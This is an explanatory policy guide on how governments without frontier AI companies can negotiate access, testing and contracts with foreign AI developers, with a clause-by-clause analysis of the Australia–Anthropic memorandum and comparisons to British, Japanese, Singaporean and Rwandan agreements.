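# How governments without frontier AI companies can work with foreign ones and stay independent

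## The countries, the companies and the three risks

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Almost all of them have their headquarters in the United States or China, but people use their models nearly everywhere. In most countries, therefore, the officials who must answer for what AI does to hospitals, banks or elections have little power over the people who build it. The engineers, training records and internal test results are all abroad, and so is the ability to switch a model off. According to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

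The home government is the government of the country where the AI company is based, and it can restrict what the company supplies abroad. A host country is a country without a frontier AI company where people use a foreign company's AI.

### Which countries have frontier companies

China belongs on the list of countries with frontier AI companies, although by the strictest definition it has none. The research group Epoch AI, which scores models on a common index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in March 2026 Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the top tier of a public ranking by human voters, alongside Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. The Chinese government also has authority over companies whose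 models much of the world builds on.

Counts of models also put the United States and China well ahead, with a few models from other countries. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. South Korea's science ministry later used the same list and counted 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean models, because Epoch AI keeps adding models retroactively. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" because a model can qualify by being highly cited. Brookings considers the Korean models impressive for the money spent on them, but not as good as the best American and Chinese systems. South Korea is therefore a host country, though a strong one.

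Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its head office in London, but Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. The London think tank Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss for Britain. Researchers tend to treat the company as American. Stanford HAI lists its work under Google, and *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), a study of how ready Europe is for AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, leaves it out of Europe's total.

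The events of autumn 2026 support that treatment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, was an early AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises government. AISI owes much of its standing to pre-release testing, in which companies voluntarily let an outside body examine a model before its general release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Washington relented in October. Butcher, citing a Telegraph story in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), reports that the restored access also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind. If that is right, a British government body needed US permission to examine the work of a company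 headquartered in London.

France and Canada still have their own AI companies, Mistral and Cohere. Both have substantial government backing, and both are behind the frontier. Negele and colleagues estimated that Mistral's best model was six to twelve months behind the leaders in late 2025. In October 2026 the company previewed Large 4, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's continuing consent. Mistral described it as competitive with the strongest open models. Independent testers rated it the best model from outside the United States and China but placed it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, as Downing reports in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026). Mistral also relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

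So a French official who wants to know what the most capable models can do still has to ask an American company. Mistral gives France a better outside option, meaning what a party would be left with if no agreement were reached. Mistral uses this as a selling point, and pitched Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026).

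### Dependence, capture and underinvestment

A country depends on a relationship if losing it would do serious harm and the country could not soon replace it. A ministry that drafts its letters with an American model does not depend on that model in this sense if it could change supplier within a week. AISI did depend on Anthropic in September 2026. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, with a model called Mythos 5.1. No other supplier could offer early access to that model.

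Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. In the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Suppose an agency with no engineers asks a company how capable a model must be before it needs outside testing, and the company suggests a level that its next few models will not reach. If the agency adopts that level, the rule serves the company by exempting those models from outside testing, even though nobody has taken a bribe and the agency may well believe the level is sound.

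Domestic underinvestment means spending less on a country's own skills, computing or companies than their benefit to the whole country would justify. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, started with €46 million. That was less than half of AISI's initial £100 million, although the AI Office has stronger legal powers and covers a much larger jurisdiction. Negele and colleagues found its team too small to keep the EU's institutions informed about frontier AI. A small budget does not prove underinvestment, because the benefit of spending more is hard to measure. A government can also overspend, for instance on a national chatbot that few people want.

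A country can have any one of these problems without the others. Britain was dependent even though it had hardly neglected testing. Bloomberg, which Stan cites, described AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, yet Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of a request from Washington, not lobbying in London. Capture can come from domestic companies, and Dickinson worries about Google and Facebook shaping the rules of their own country. A country that barely uses AI would lose little if it were cut off and may have no AI regulator to capture, but it could still be training far too few engineers.

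Spending more does not always end dependence, either. Japan's Noetra project has drawn investment from 44 companies and organisations to build models for robots and factories. But its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that this leaves it within reach of US jurisdiction.

Still, each problem can lead to the next. A government that employs few experts has to get its facts from the companies. Dickinson cites scholarship that lists a lack of expertise and resources among the reasons agencies turn to industry for guidance. A regulator that learns the subject from one company is more likely to write rules that suit that company and less likely to object when public services sign contracts that are hard to leave, which deepens dependence. Dependence then worsens the other two problems. Officials who fear losing a model may hesitate to fine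 its maker, and a finance ministry that can rent the best model available has less reason to pay for a weaker one at home.

These links are plausible but not automatic, and Britain's experience is partly evidence against them. Negele and colleagues suggest that the expertise Britain built up, with at least 300 people working on AI policy and monitoring across AISI and its parent department, helped it gain wide access to test American models. In 2025, when Britain already had that access, the government pledged AISI a further £240 million, so working closely with the companies did not lead it to stop spending on its own expertise.

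### Regulator access and user access

Governments and journalists often argued in 2026 about "access" to AI models, but they used the word for two different things. Regulator access means being able to examine a model or its records in order to judge the model and its maker. AISI's pre-release testing is an example, even though AISI has no power to compel the companies. User access means being able to use a model, as when an electricity company uses the same model to find flaws in its control software.

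User access to most models causes no dispute. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It reports that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. The disputes of 2026 concerned a few models that companies thought too dangerous for general release.

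Anthropic announced in April that the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos posed a global threat to cybersecurity, and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could fix their software first. The European Commission then spent weeks asking for the model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. It was not always clear why the Commission wanted it.

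LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* shows both meanings of access in a single week of May. OpenAI offered the Commission user access to a cyber model, and George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for the company, spoke of making sure that Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described a regulator's access when he said that the Commission would make sure to receive access to Mythos, if it needed it, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Those powers are for checking whether a company has adequate safeguards. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that at the end of the month Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask, at the same meetings, for more information about Mythos and for its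 availability in the EU.

Anthropic responded by offering user access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA was to join Project Glasswing, which let important organisations try Mythos before its wider release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The United States then issued its export order. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", MLex reported. ENISA received the newer Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews.

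Regnier said ENISA was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express. The AI Act gives the legal power to evaluate models to the AI Office, so the word "testing" makes ENISA's work sound more like AISI's than it is. An agency can use a model for months to strengthen Europe's networks without learning how the company trained it or what warning signs the company saw during training.

Confusing user access with regulator access can weaken a government's position in negotiation. A company has commercial reasons to grant user access, since a satisfied user may become a paying one, whereas regulator access may lead to a critical report or a delayed launch. If a minister asks only for "access", the company can offer whichever kind suits it better. If it refuses user access, the country's systems may be less well defended in an attack. A refusal of regulator access doesn't disrupt the country's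 services, but it leaves officials knowing less about what is coming.

### Why cooperate, and why keep a distance

The companies hold knowledge that nobody else has, and they publish less of it than they used to. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest models, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Officials who rely on published work will tend to learn of a dangerous ability only after the model is in use. Testing before release can give them weeks of warning, but only if the developer allows it.

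Governments often seek such cooperation through a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent, usually without legal force, between a government and a company or another government. Safety institutes have made similar agreements with each other. The American and British institutes signed the first formal partnership in April 2024 and pledged to share evaluation data and run joint red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or unintended outputs. Singapore signed a memorandum with Britain that November, and Canada followed in June 2025 with an arrangement that also included Cohere, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

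One argument for keeping a distance from foreign AI companies is that they and their governments can easily withdraw access they gave voluntarily. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) called AISI's position a system of patronage, dependent on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. Access was restored a few weeks after the article appeared in September, but this does not refute Dacombe's argument, because the US government again made the decision. Dependence can also bias a testing team's judgement, because a team that needs a company's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

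Dickinson draws a much stronger conclusion from the danger of capture, which is that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to the general law of contracts, fraud and negligence. Companies would then have fewer special rules to shape, but governments would still need their cooperation, because a court deciding whether a developer was negligent needs facts that the developer holds.

Officials can also overrate what they are missing. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May 2026, when the EU had no access to Mythos, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already successfully patching their own weaknesses with less sophisticated models. He said he did not expect a "doomsday". Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" to countries that choose to rely on a superpower's AI. A country that follows this advice puts the terms in writing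 where it can, works out what it is giving in exchange, keeps enough engineers to evaluate the systems it relies on, and preserves a way to leave if the terms get worse.

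## Working out what the country needs and what it can bargain with

Before a government negotiates with a frontier AI company, it should work out how badly it needs the company and how badly the company needs it. A simple table is enough to start with. Officials give each thing they want its own row and record what losing it would cost, how long it would take to replace, and what the company wants in return. A row headed "access to AI" would be too broad, because it would mix regulator access with user access. For a country with a small testing team, a first draft might look like this:

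| What the country wants | Cost of losing it | Time to replace it | What the company wants in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early testing | Officials learn of dangerous abilities only at release, or later | No substitute exists for that model before its release | Expert findings about flaws, and credibility with buyers |
| Incident reports | Regulators hear of failures from victims or the press | A year or more, to pass a law or build a reporting system | Confidentiality |
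| Cyber-defence use | Flaws in power or banking software stay open for longer | Days to months, depending on how good the next-best model is | Evidence that the model works on critical systems |
| Public-service use | Slower services and retraining for staff | Weeks if contracts and software allow a switch, years if they don't | Revenue and a well-known customer |

The cost column may need several figures, because a supplier can fail a country in different ways. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes three in *Import Imperatives*. The supplier can raise its prices or hold back its best version, which a country can guard against by staying able to switch. It can ration supply when computing power is short, which is a reason to use several suppliers with data centres in different places. Or it can cut the country off. Leicht thinks no country can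 fully insure against this, but a government can run its most sensitive systems on secure machines at home and keep a somewhat weaker model from a trusted ally in reserve.

Gupta (2026) adds in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that a provider under pressure from its home government could quietly slow its responses or substitute an older model, and deny that anything had changed. Gupta gives no example of this happening to an AI customer. A department could check for it cheaply by running the same tests every month.

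A department can also easily check its estimates of replacement time by running its service on the second-best model for a day and seeing what breaks. The estimates will change as the technology does, so officials should date the table and revise it regularly. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". When this premium shrinks, user access becomes easier to replace, but early testing doesn't, because its purpose is to examine a particular new model.

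Officials may find the last column the hardest to fill in, since companies want more than money. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, notes that data centres abroad would give an AI company more leverage against its own government. Companies have reason to want that leverage. Gupta recounts that in March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

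The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism would be a mistake* suggests sorting what a country needs into three groups. The government should directly control a few critical things, such as sensitive data. It can steer others through regulation and purchasing. It has to depend on outsiders for the rest, including most frontier capabilities, and should negotiate the terms.

### What gives a country bargaining power

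The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If any single asset gives a smaller country power over a larger one, this one should. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this idea by interviewing former US and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024, when the United States was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an older type of machine to China.

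The Dutch did less well out of their January 2023 deal with the United States than ASML's sales to China suggest. ASML kept shipping machines to China under Dutch licences after the deal, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% to 29% in a year, but the two governments had settled the timetable in advance. When Washington noticed the scale of the shipments, the Dutch revoked licences, and by then the United States had extended its own export rules to more ASML machines. The former US officials said the United States held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

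The United States could have gone further because ASML depends on it. The light source for its best machines comes from San Diego, for example. Dylan concludes that an asset gives a country real leverage only under three conditions:

- the larger power cannot easily replace it
- losing it would hurt the larger power more than the smaller one
- the smaller country can withstand retaliation, including in areas such as finance and defence

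Former US officials have little reason to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch were also resisting a demand, not trading chip machines for access to AI. Still, few countries own anything as hard to replace as ASML, so the conditions are useful for judging other assets.

Market size helps the EU most. Brookings notes that access to the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave. A large population doesn't guarantee a large market for AI. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, but Chatham House reports that gaps in skills and literacy limit how much AI they use. Forethought recommends wide adoption, because a company loses more by cutting off a country that uses its models heavily. But the country also loses more, so adoption helps its position only if users can switch to other models. A government can bargain with access to its market if it has the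 legal power to fine a company or keep it out, but this achieves little against a company that would not mind staying away.

Energy may be the best asset for countries that have plenty of it. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States. The United Arab Emirates used its energy, capital and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, a US data-centre programme, and Chatham House says one result was access to advanced models. But energy-rich countries compete with each other. A company that dislikes Norway's terms, for example, can try Canada, Sweden or the Gulf. A country offering land and power should therefore settle the terms of access before it grants the permit.

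Industrial data is scarcer. Brookings argues that the data Japanese manufacturers have built up over decades would be hard to replicate elsewhere, and that companies could train shared models on it without the raw data leaving the factory. The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that bargaining with such data would ruin Europe's position, because a model embedded in a manufacturer would take in its processes, trade secrets, prices and margins, and a factory that ran on one model would no longer have an alternative. Keeping raw data on site would partly address the worry about secrecy, but the factory would still depend on that model.

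Talent is hard to use as leverage because people can leave. A company that wants a country's researchers can hire them or buy their employer, as Google did with DeepMind. According to Chatham House, that sale started a steady flow of AI specialists from Britain to the United States.

Skill at testing models looks more promising, since a company cannot easily buy a government's independent judgement. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that trust in large models comes to depend on audits and certificates because nobody can fully explain how the models reach their outputs. In Tran's account, countries that can carry out credible audits and certification, such as South Korea and Singapore, gain influence between the United States and China. This theory is about diplomacy and does not show that companies give access in return for testing skill. In Britain, which offers more direct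 evidence, AISI's expertise probably helped it get models early but did not protect that access when the White House objected.

A company gains from telling customers that a respected institute has examined its model, but only if the institute was free to criticise it. Public endorsement is tempting to offer because it takes a government almost no money or effort. However, a government that promises praise in return for access will soon find that its praise is worthless, and it will have compromised its regulator.

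### A worked example

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. When the two sides can freely share the gains, each gets the value of its outside option (what it would have without the agreement), plus half of what is left. This division maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

Suppose that an agreement on testing and cyber-defence would be worth 100 to a country and a company together, in millions of dollars a year. Without an agreement, the company would still make 30 from ordinary sales in the country, and the country would get 10 from published research and cheaper models. The country's share is then:

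10 + (100 − 10 − 30)/2 = 40

The company gets the other 60. Now suppose the country trains its own testers and prepares a second supplier, raising its outside option to 40. Its share becomes:

40 + (100 − 40 − 30)/2 = 55

The outside option has risen by 30, but the country's share has risen by only 15. If the preparations cost 20 a year, better terms alone would not pay for them. They might still be worthwhile as insurance, because the country would be 30 better off if the talks collapsed.

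A law that let the government keep the company out of the market until it cooperated could improve the terms just as much. The company's outside option would fall from 30 to 0, and the country would get 10 + (100 − 10 − 0)/2 = 55. But if the talks failed, the country would have only 10 instead of 40.

A country can also raise its outside option by dealing with China as well as the US. Forethought argues that US allies need a credible Chinese alternative to insist on access to American models. Kazakhstan already has investment from both sides, and Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes it as in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, and joined a Chinese organisation for AI cooperation. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported in August, telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative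 initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. An alternative that angers the other side can shrink the joint gain while raising the country's outside option.

Real negotiators would have to guess most of these numbers, and the rule can mislead even when the guesses are good. It assumes that both sides will negotiate, but a company may ignore a small market. For example, if the joint gain is 4 and neither side has an alternative, the rule gives each side 2. A company that would have to spend 3 on lawyers and engineers to reach the agreement will not negotiate.

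The rule also assumes that promises are binding. Caffarra writes that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. That is too sweeping, but it is a fair warning about a memorandum of understanding with no legal force. Suppose the country in the example secures its 55, then disbands its testers and drops its second supplier because the agreement seems safe. Its outside option falls back to 10, so when the company asks to revise the terms, the country can expect only 40.

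A home government with a veto is a third party to the bargain. The US directive of June 2026 came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount. Suppose the home government has an outside option of zero and demands an equal share of the 60 left over in the original example. The country then gets 10 + 60/3 = 30, the company gets 50, and the home government gets 20, perhaps as a trade concession. The home government may also refuse whatever it is offered if it thinks its security is at stake.

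### The dispute over leverage

A country can use its bargaining power to secure its own access to AI, or to change how foreign companies develop it. Leicht supports the first and thinks the second is hopeless for middle powers, which are states with some international influence that are not superpowers.

Frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, and Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the US government will not let other countries dictate its AI policy. He accepts that rules for a large market can sometimes change products elsewhere, as the EU's data protection law did. But he thinks such rules work best when mid-level officials settle them quietly, and AI now has the attention of presidents. A company that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration for help. Leicht adds that bargaining power is scarce, so a country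 that uses it to make AI safer for the whole world has less left for its own needs.

He thinks these countries should concentrate on deployment, meaning how people use AI within their borders. They should build defences against misuse, because criminals will look for rich populations whose governments have been slow to prepare. They should also protect their economies, because a host country cannot easily tax an American company to support the workers the company displaces. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) says that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

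One reply is that a country can have power over a technology without building it. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) draws on research that defines digital sovereignty as the ability to shape how technology behaves through rules, standards and market leverage. Leicht partly agrees. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI "a very effective implementation tool", and grants that conditions for entering a vital market can force a company to change how it develops its models. But he doubts whether the EU would enforce its rules once they hurt. That is a prediction, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

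Others, such as Winter-Levy and colleagues, think that controlling a supply-chain chokepoint would be valuable in almost any future. They expect it to matter most if AI advances quickly and the best models pull far ahead, since Washington would then have the strongest reasons to restrict those models. Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says that using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal". The ASML interviews support that warning, at least for a country acting alone.

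Several countries might do better together. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that allies pool what they have, including Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and bargain jointly for access to frontier models. A group could withstand retaliation that would be too much for the Netherlands alone. Nobody has tried this on a serious scale, and guywj admits that Washington might get the members to give in one by one. The proposal seeks access to models, so its success would not disprove Leicht's claim about development. Even the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with only the United States and China on its governing council, though it allows for adding states that have "specific leverage over AI development".

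The evidence so far supports Leicht's view of what a single middle power can do. It is much less clear for the EU, which has a large market and new legal powers, and for a coalition that does not yet exist. Officials can fill in most of their table without settling the question, because early testing and incident reports help a country protect its banks and hospitals whether or not they change how a company trains its next model.

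### Informed dependence

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with a superpower, pool resources with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. The paper recommends "informed dependence" to countries that align with a superpower.

Chatham House recommends a written bilateral agreement that sets out what each side owes the other, what access is guaranteed, who controls the data and when either side may suspend the deal. A country should also keep its own engineers and a way to leave the deal, and use its energy, location or market to win concessions when it aligns with a foreign partner.

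Chatham House acknowledges that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. The junior partner may also have to adopt standards it dislikes, and it may lose access to the rival bloc's technology. Knowing these risks lets ministers decide whether the bargain is worth it, though it does not make the country less dependent.

The advice is easiest to follow for public services, where a government can write portability into its contracts and rehearse a change of supplier. Early testing has no second supplier, so the most a government can do is negotiate for notice before access stops and plan how its testers will work without the model. Terms agreed with Anthropic alone would not have stopped the US directive of June 2026, because the company had to obey it. A country that relies on early testing therefore needs commitments from both the company and its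 home government.

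## Choosing what kind of agreement to sign

A government can talk to a frontier AI company informally, sign a memorandum of understanding with it, agree a research programme with it, buy its products, or pass a law that the company must obey. Most governments do several of these at once. A document's title doesn't reliably show how binding it is, so officials should check what each one commits the parties to do and how it ends.

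| Form | What it binds | How fast | Who sees it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Nothing | Days to weeks | The participants, unless someone obtains the records | Either side stops replying |
| Memorandum | Usually only reputations | One to five months | The public, if the government publishes the text | At any time, or on an expiry date if it has one |
| Research agreement | Depends on the text, but often data handling and confidentiality | Months, or less if the two teams already work together | The teams, then readers of any published results | When the project or term finishes |
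| Purchase contract | Price, service, data handling and whatever else the buyer negotiates | Months, if there is a tender | The buyer and supplier, while outsiders may see only a summary | On expiry, or under a termination clause |
| Statutory duty | Every company the law covers, willing or not | A year or more | Everyone | When the legislature repeals or amends it |

On 11 May 2026, officials from South Korea's science and foreign ministries, its intelligence service and several other bodies met Anthropic informally to discuss the threat from models such as Mythos. They asked the company to share information before it disclosed vulnerabilities, Digital Today (2026) reported. About five weeks later, in June, the science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic. A meeting is the quickest way to ask an urgent question, but the company has no obligation to answer.

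A purchase contract can be much firmer. Nigeria defeated a lawsuit from a British software supplier because their contract counted work as delivered only after it had passed a user acceptance test (Harris, 2026, *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?*). But Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, calls the use of contracts to settle what AI may do "governance by procurement", and objects that the public can't see the terms or hold anyone to account for them.

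The needs in the previous section's table suit different kinds of agreement. Public-service use fits best in a purchase contract, because a ministry needs enforceable promises about price and continuity. Incident reports will probably need a law eventually, since companies have little reason to volunteer bad news. For early testing, governments tend to begin with a memorandum, because purchase contracts mostly cover finished products and laws take time. Australia did so in April 2026, when it had no AI-specific legislation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government*.

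### The Australian memorandum, clause by clause

Industry minister Tim Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the agreement in Canberra on 1 April 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text as *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). It opens with a shared "positive vision" of AI, praise for Australia as a trusted partner, and a commitment by Anthropic to uphold Australian laws and values. In clause 1.4, the parties state that they "intend to cooperate and align efforts" in the ways that follow. Safety takes up one and a half of the nine remaining clauses.

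Clause 2.1 is the main safety clause. Anthropic and public safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, are to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" to reach a common view of AI's capabilities and risks. The clause does not specify any model, date or kind of access. In clause 2.2, Anthropic says it will explore working with Australian universities, including on safety research, but the same sentence also covers expanding its own presence in the country.

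The other clauses are about the economy:

- Clause 3.1 draws on the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to study productivity in mining, farming, health care and finance.
- In clause 3.2, Anthropic recognises that Australia needs more energy and transmission lines, and welcomes talks on planning them.
- In clause 3.3, Anthropic says it will align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres.
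- Clause 4.1 covers forecasts of the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in Australia and the wider region.
- Clause 5.1 supports start-ups, research, education and training.
- In clause 5.2, Anthropic "intends to take steps" towards giving local industry and researchers access to its infrastructure, and says it will support workers' skills.
- Clause 5.3 has the parties explore uses of AI in the public service, including "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values".

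The promise on data centres is the firmest, because Anthropic "will align" with a published document and an official could check whether it has. By contrast, nobody could say whether Anthropic had broken clause 2.1, because a single meeting would count as a technical exchange.

Emails released under freedom-of-information law show that the government and Anthropic were discussing a memorandum by November 2025 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). On 6 February an adviser to the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, told Anthropic that the government had accepted its changes "with only two minor exceptions", though this does not show how extensive those changes were. In the same email the adviser proposed adding clause 5.3, on the public service. Five days later the draft had "in-principle support across the system", but the adviser was still planning meetings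 with Anthropic on what the AI Safety Institute would do. The government had therefore settled most of the agreement before discussing the institute's role with the company.

In March, the department asked for the memorandum to recognise its data-centre expectations. Other papers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that it had consulted Anthropic while writing them. The firmest promise in the memorandum was therefore to follow a document that the company had been able to comment on. Governments routinely consult the companies that a policy affects, and the released papers do not show that Anthropic weakened anything.

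### The closing terms

The memorandum ends with a statement that it is "not intended to have legal effect". If Anthropic never held a technical exchange, Australia could complain in public but could not sue. The same would be true for Anthropic if the government lost interest.

The next term rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. This matters because a signing ceremony with ministers could lead officials to think the company is a favoured supplier. But the document has no legal force, so a rival that lost a tender unfairly would have to rely on Australia's procurement rules. The mention of regulatory decisions is still useful, and Britain's memoranda with AI companies have no such wording.

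The agreement is not exclusive either, so Australia can make similar arrangements with other companies. The parties may also sign separate agreements with each other on particular subjects, which leaves room for a proper testing agreement, but neither is required to. The briefing for ministers, released as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), compares the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate details on safety or public-service use.

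The text has no expiry date, no review, and no rule about what the safety institute may publish.

### What the company announced

In its announcement on the day of signing, Anthropic described the agreement in stronger terms. It said cooperation with the AI Safety Institute was central to the memorandum. The company would share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". Anthropic compared this to its arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, where it said early access had helped governments form an independent view.

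The memorandum does not contain the word "evaluation" or mention early access. Australia had only the company's public statement that it would take part in joint evaluations, though a reader of the announcement could easily think Australia had secured what Britain's AISI had. The vagueness may partly reflect how new the Australian institute was. Almost eight weeks after the signing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established".

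Anthropic also announced A$3 million in credits for using its Claude models, to be shared by four research institutions for work that included diagnosing rare genetic diseases and studying childhood heart disease. Credits can give a company influence, and they are worth less to a researcher than cash, which could pay for any model or another member of staff. The memorandum does not mention the credits, so Anthropic could stop them without departing from anything it had signed with the government.

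The two sides also emphasised different things. Anthropic put safety first, while the ministers' brief listed encouraging Anthropic's investment first among Australia's aims. In a joint release with Charlton, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (2026), Ayres said the deal showed Australia was "open for business". Neither the memorandum nor the announcement commits Anthropic to building a data centre, and the company said only that it was exploring such investments.

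### How other memoranda compare

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, has published its memoranda with three companies. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) looks like a model for the Australian one, because both cover the Economic Index, start-ups, supply chains and public services in similar language. An official who receives a first draft from a company should compare it with what the company has signed elsewhere.

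DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative about safety. The cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company goes further and offers AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text doesn't define "priority" or specify whether the access covers models before release. Google DeepMind's head office is in London, but the agreement is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

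Several Asian governments have kept their safety agreements separate from investment. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 that covers only the science of evaluating models. The institute's official summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and best practice on evaluation methods and does not mention access to models. The institute's agreement with OpenAI also covers cybersecurity, but it only "aims to explore opportunities for cooperation", according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026).

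Singapore's agreement with OpenAI is almost the opposite. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information lists three pillars: an applied AI laboratory, training, and wider access to AI tools. None of them concerns safety testing. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million and plans to create over 200 technical jobs.

Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic in February 2026. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation says in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* that the memorandum covers health, education and tools for government software developers. Anthropic says it formalises an earlier education deal that included 2,000 Claude licences for teachers. Harris reported in March that the parties had not shared its details.

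The table is based on the full texts of the Australian and British agreements, and on official summaries or press reports of the others, which may have terms not shown here.

| Agreement | Testing | Publishing findings | Purchasing | Review and end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" | No term | No preference in procurement, grants or regulation | Neither |
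| Britain–Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | No term | Leaves future procurement decisions open | Neither |
| Britain–OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible information sharing and safety research with AISI | No term | Leaves future procurement decisions open | Neither |
| Britain–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI | No term | No advantage or disadvantage in competitions; no intent to create conflicts of interest | Ends after 36 months; no review |
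| Japan–Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of evaluation methods | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
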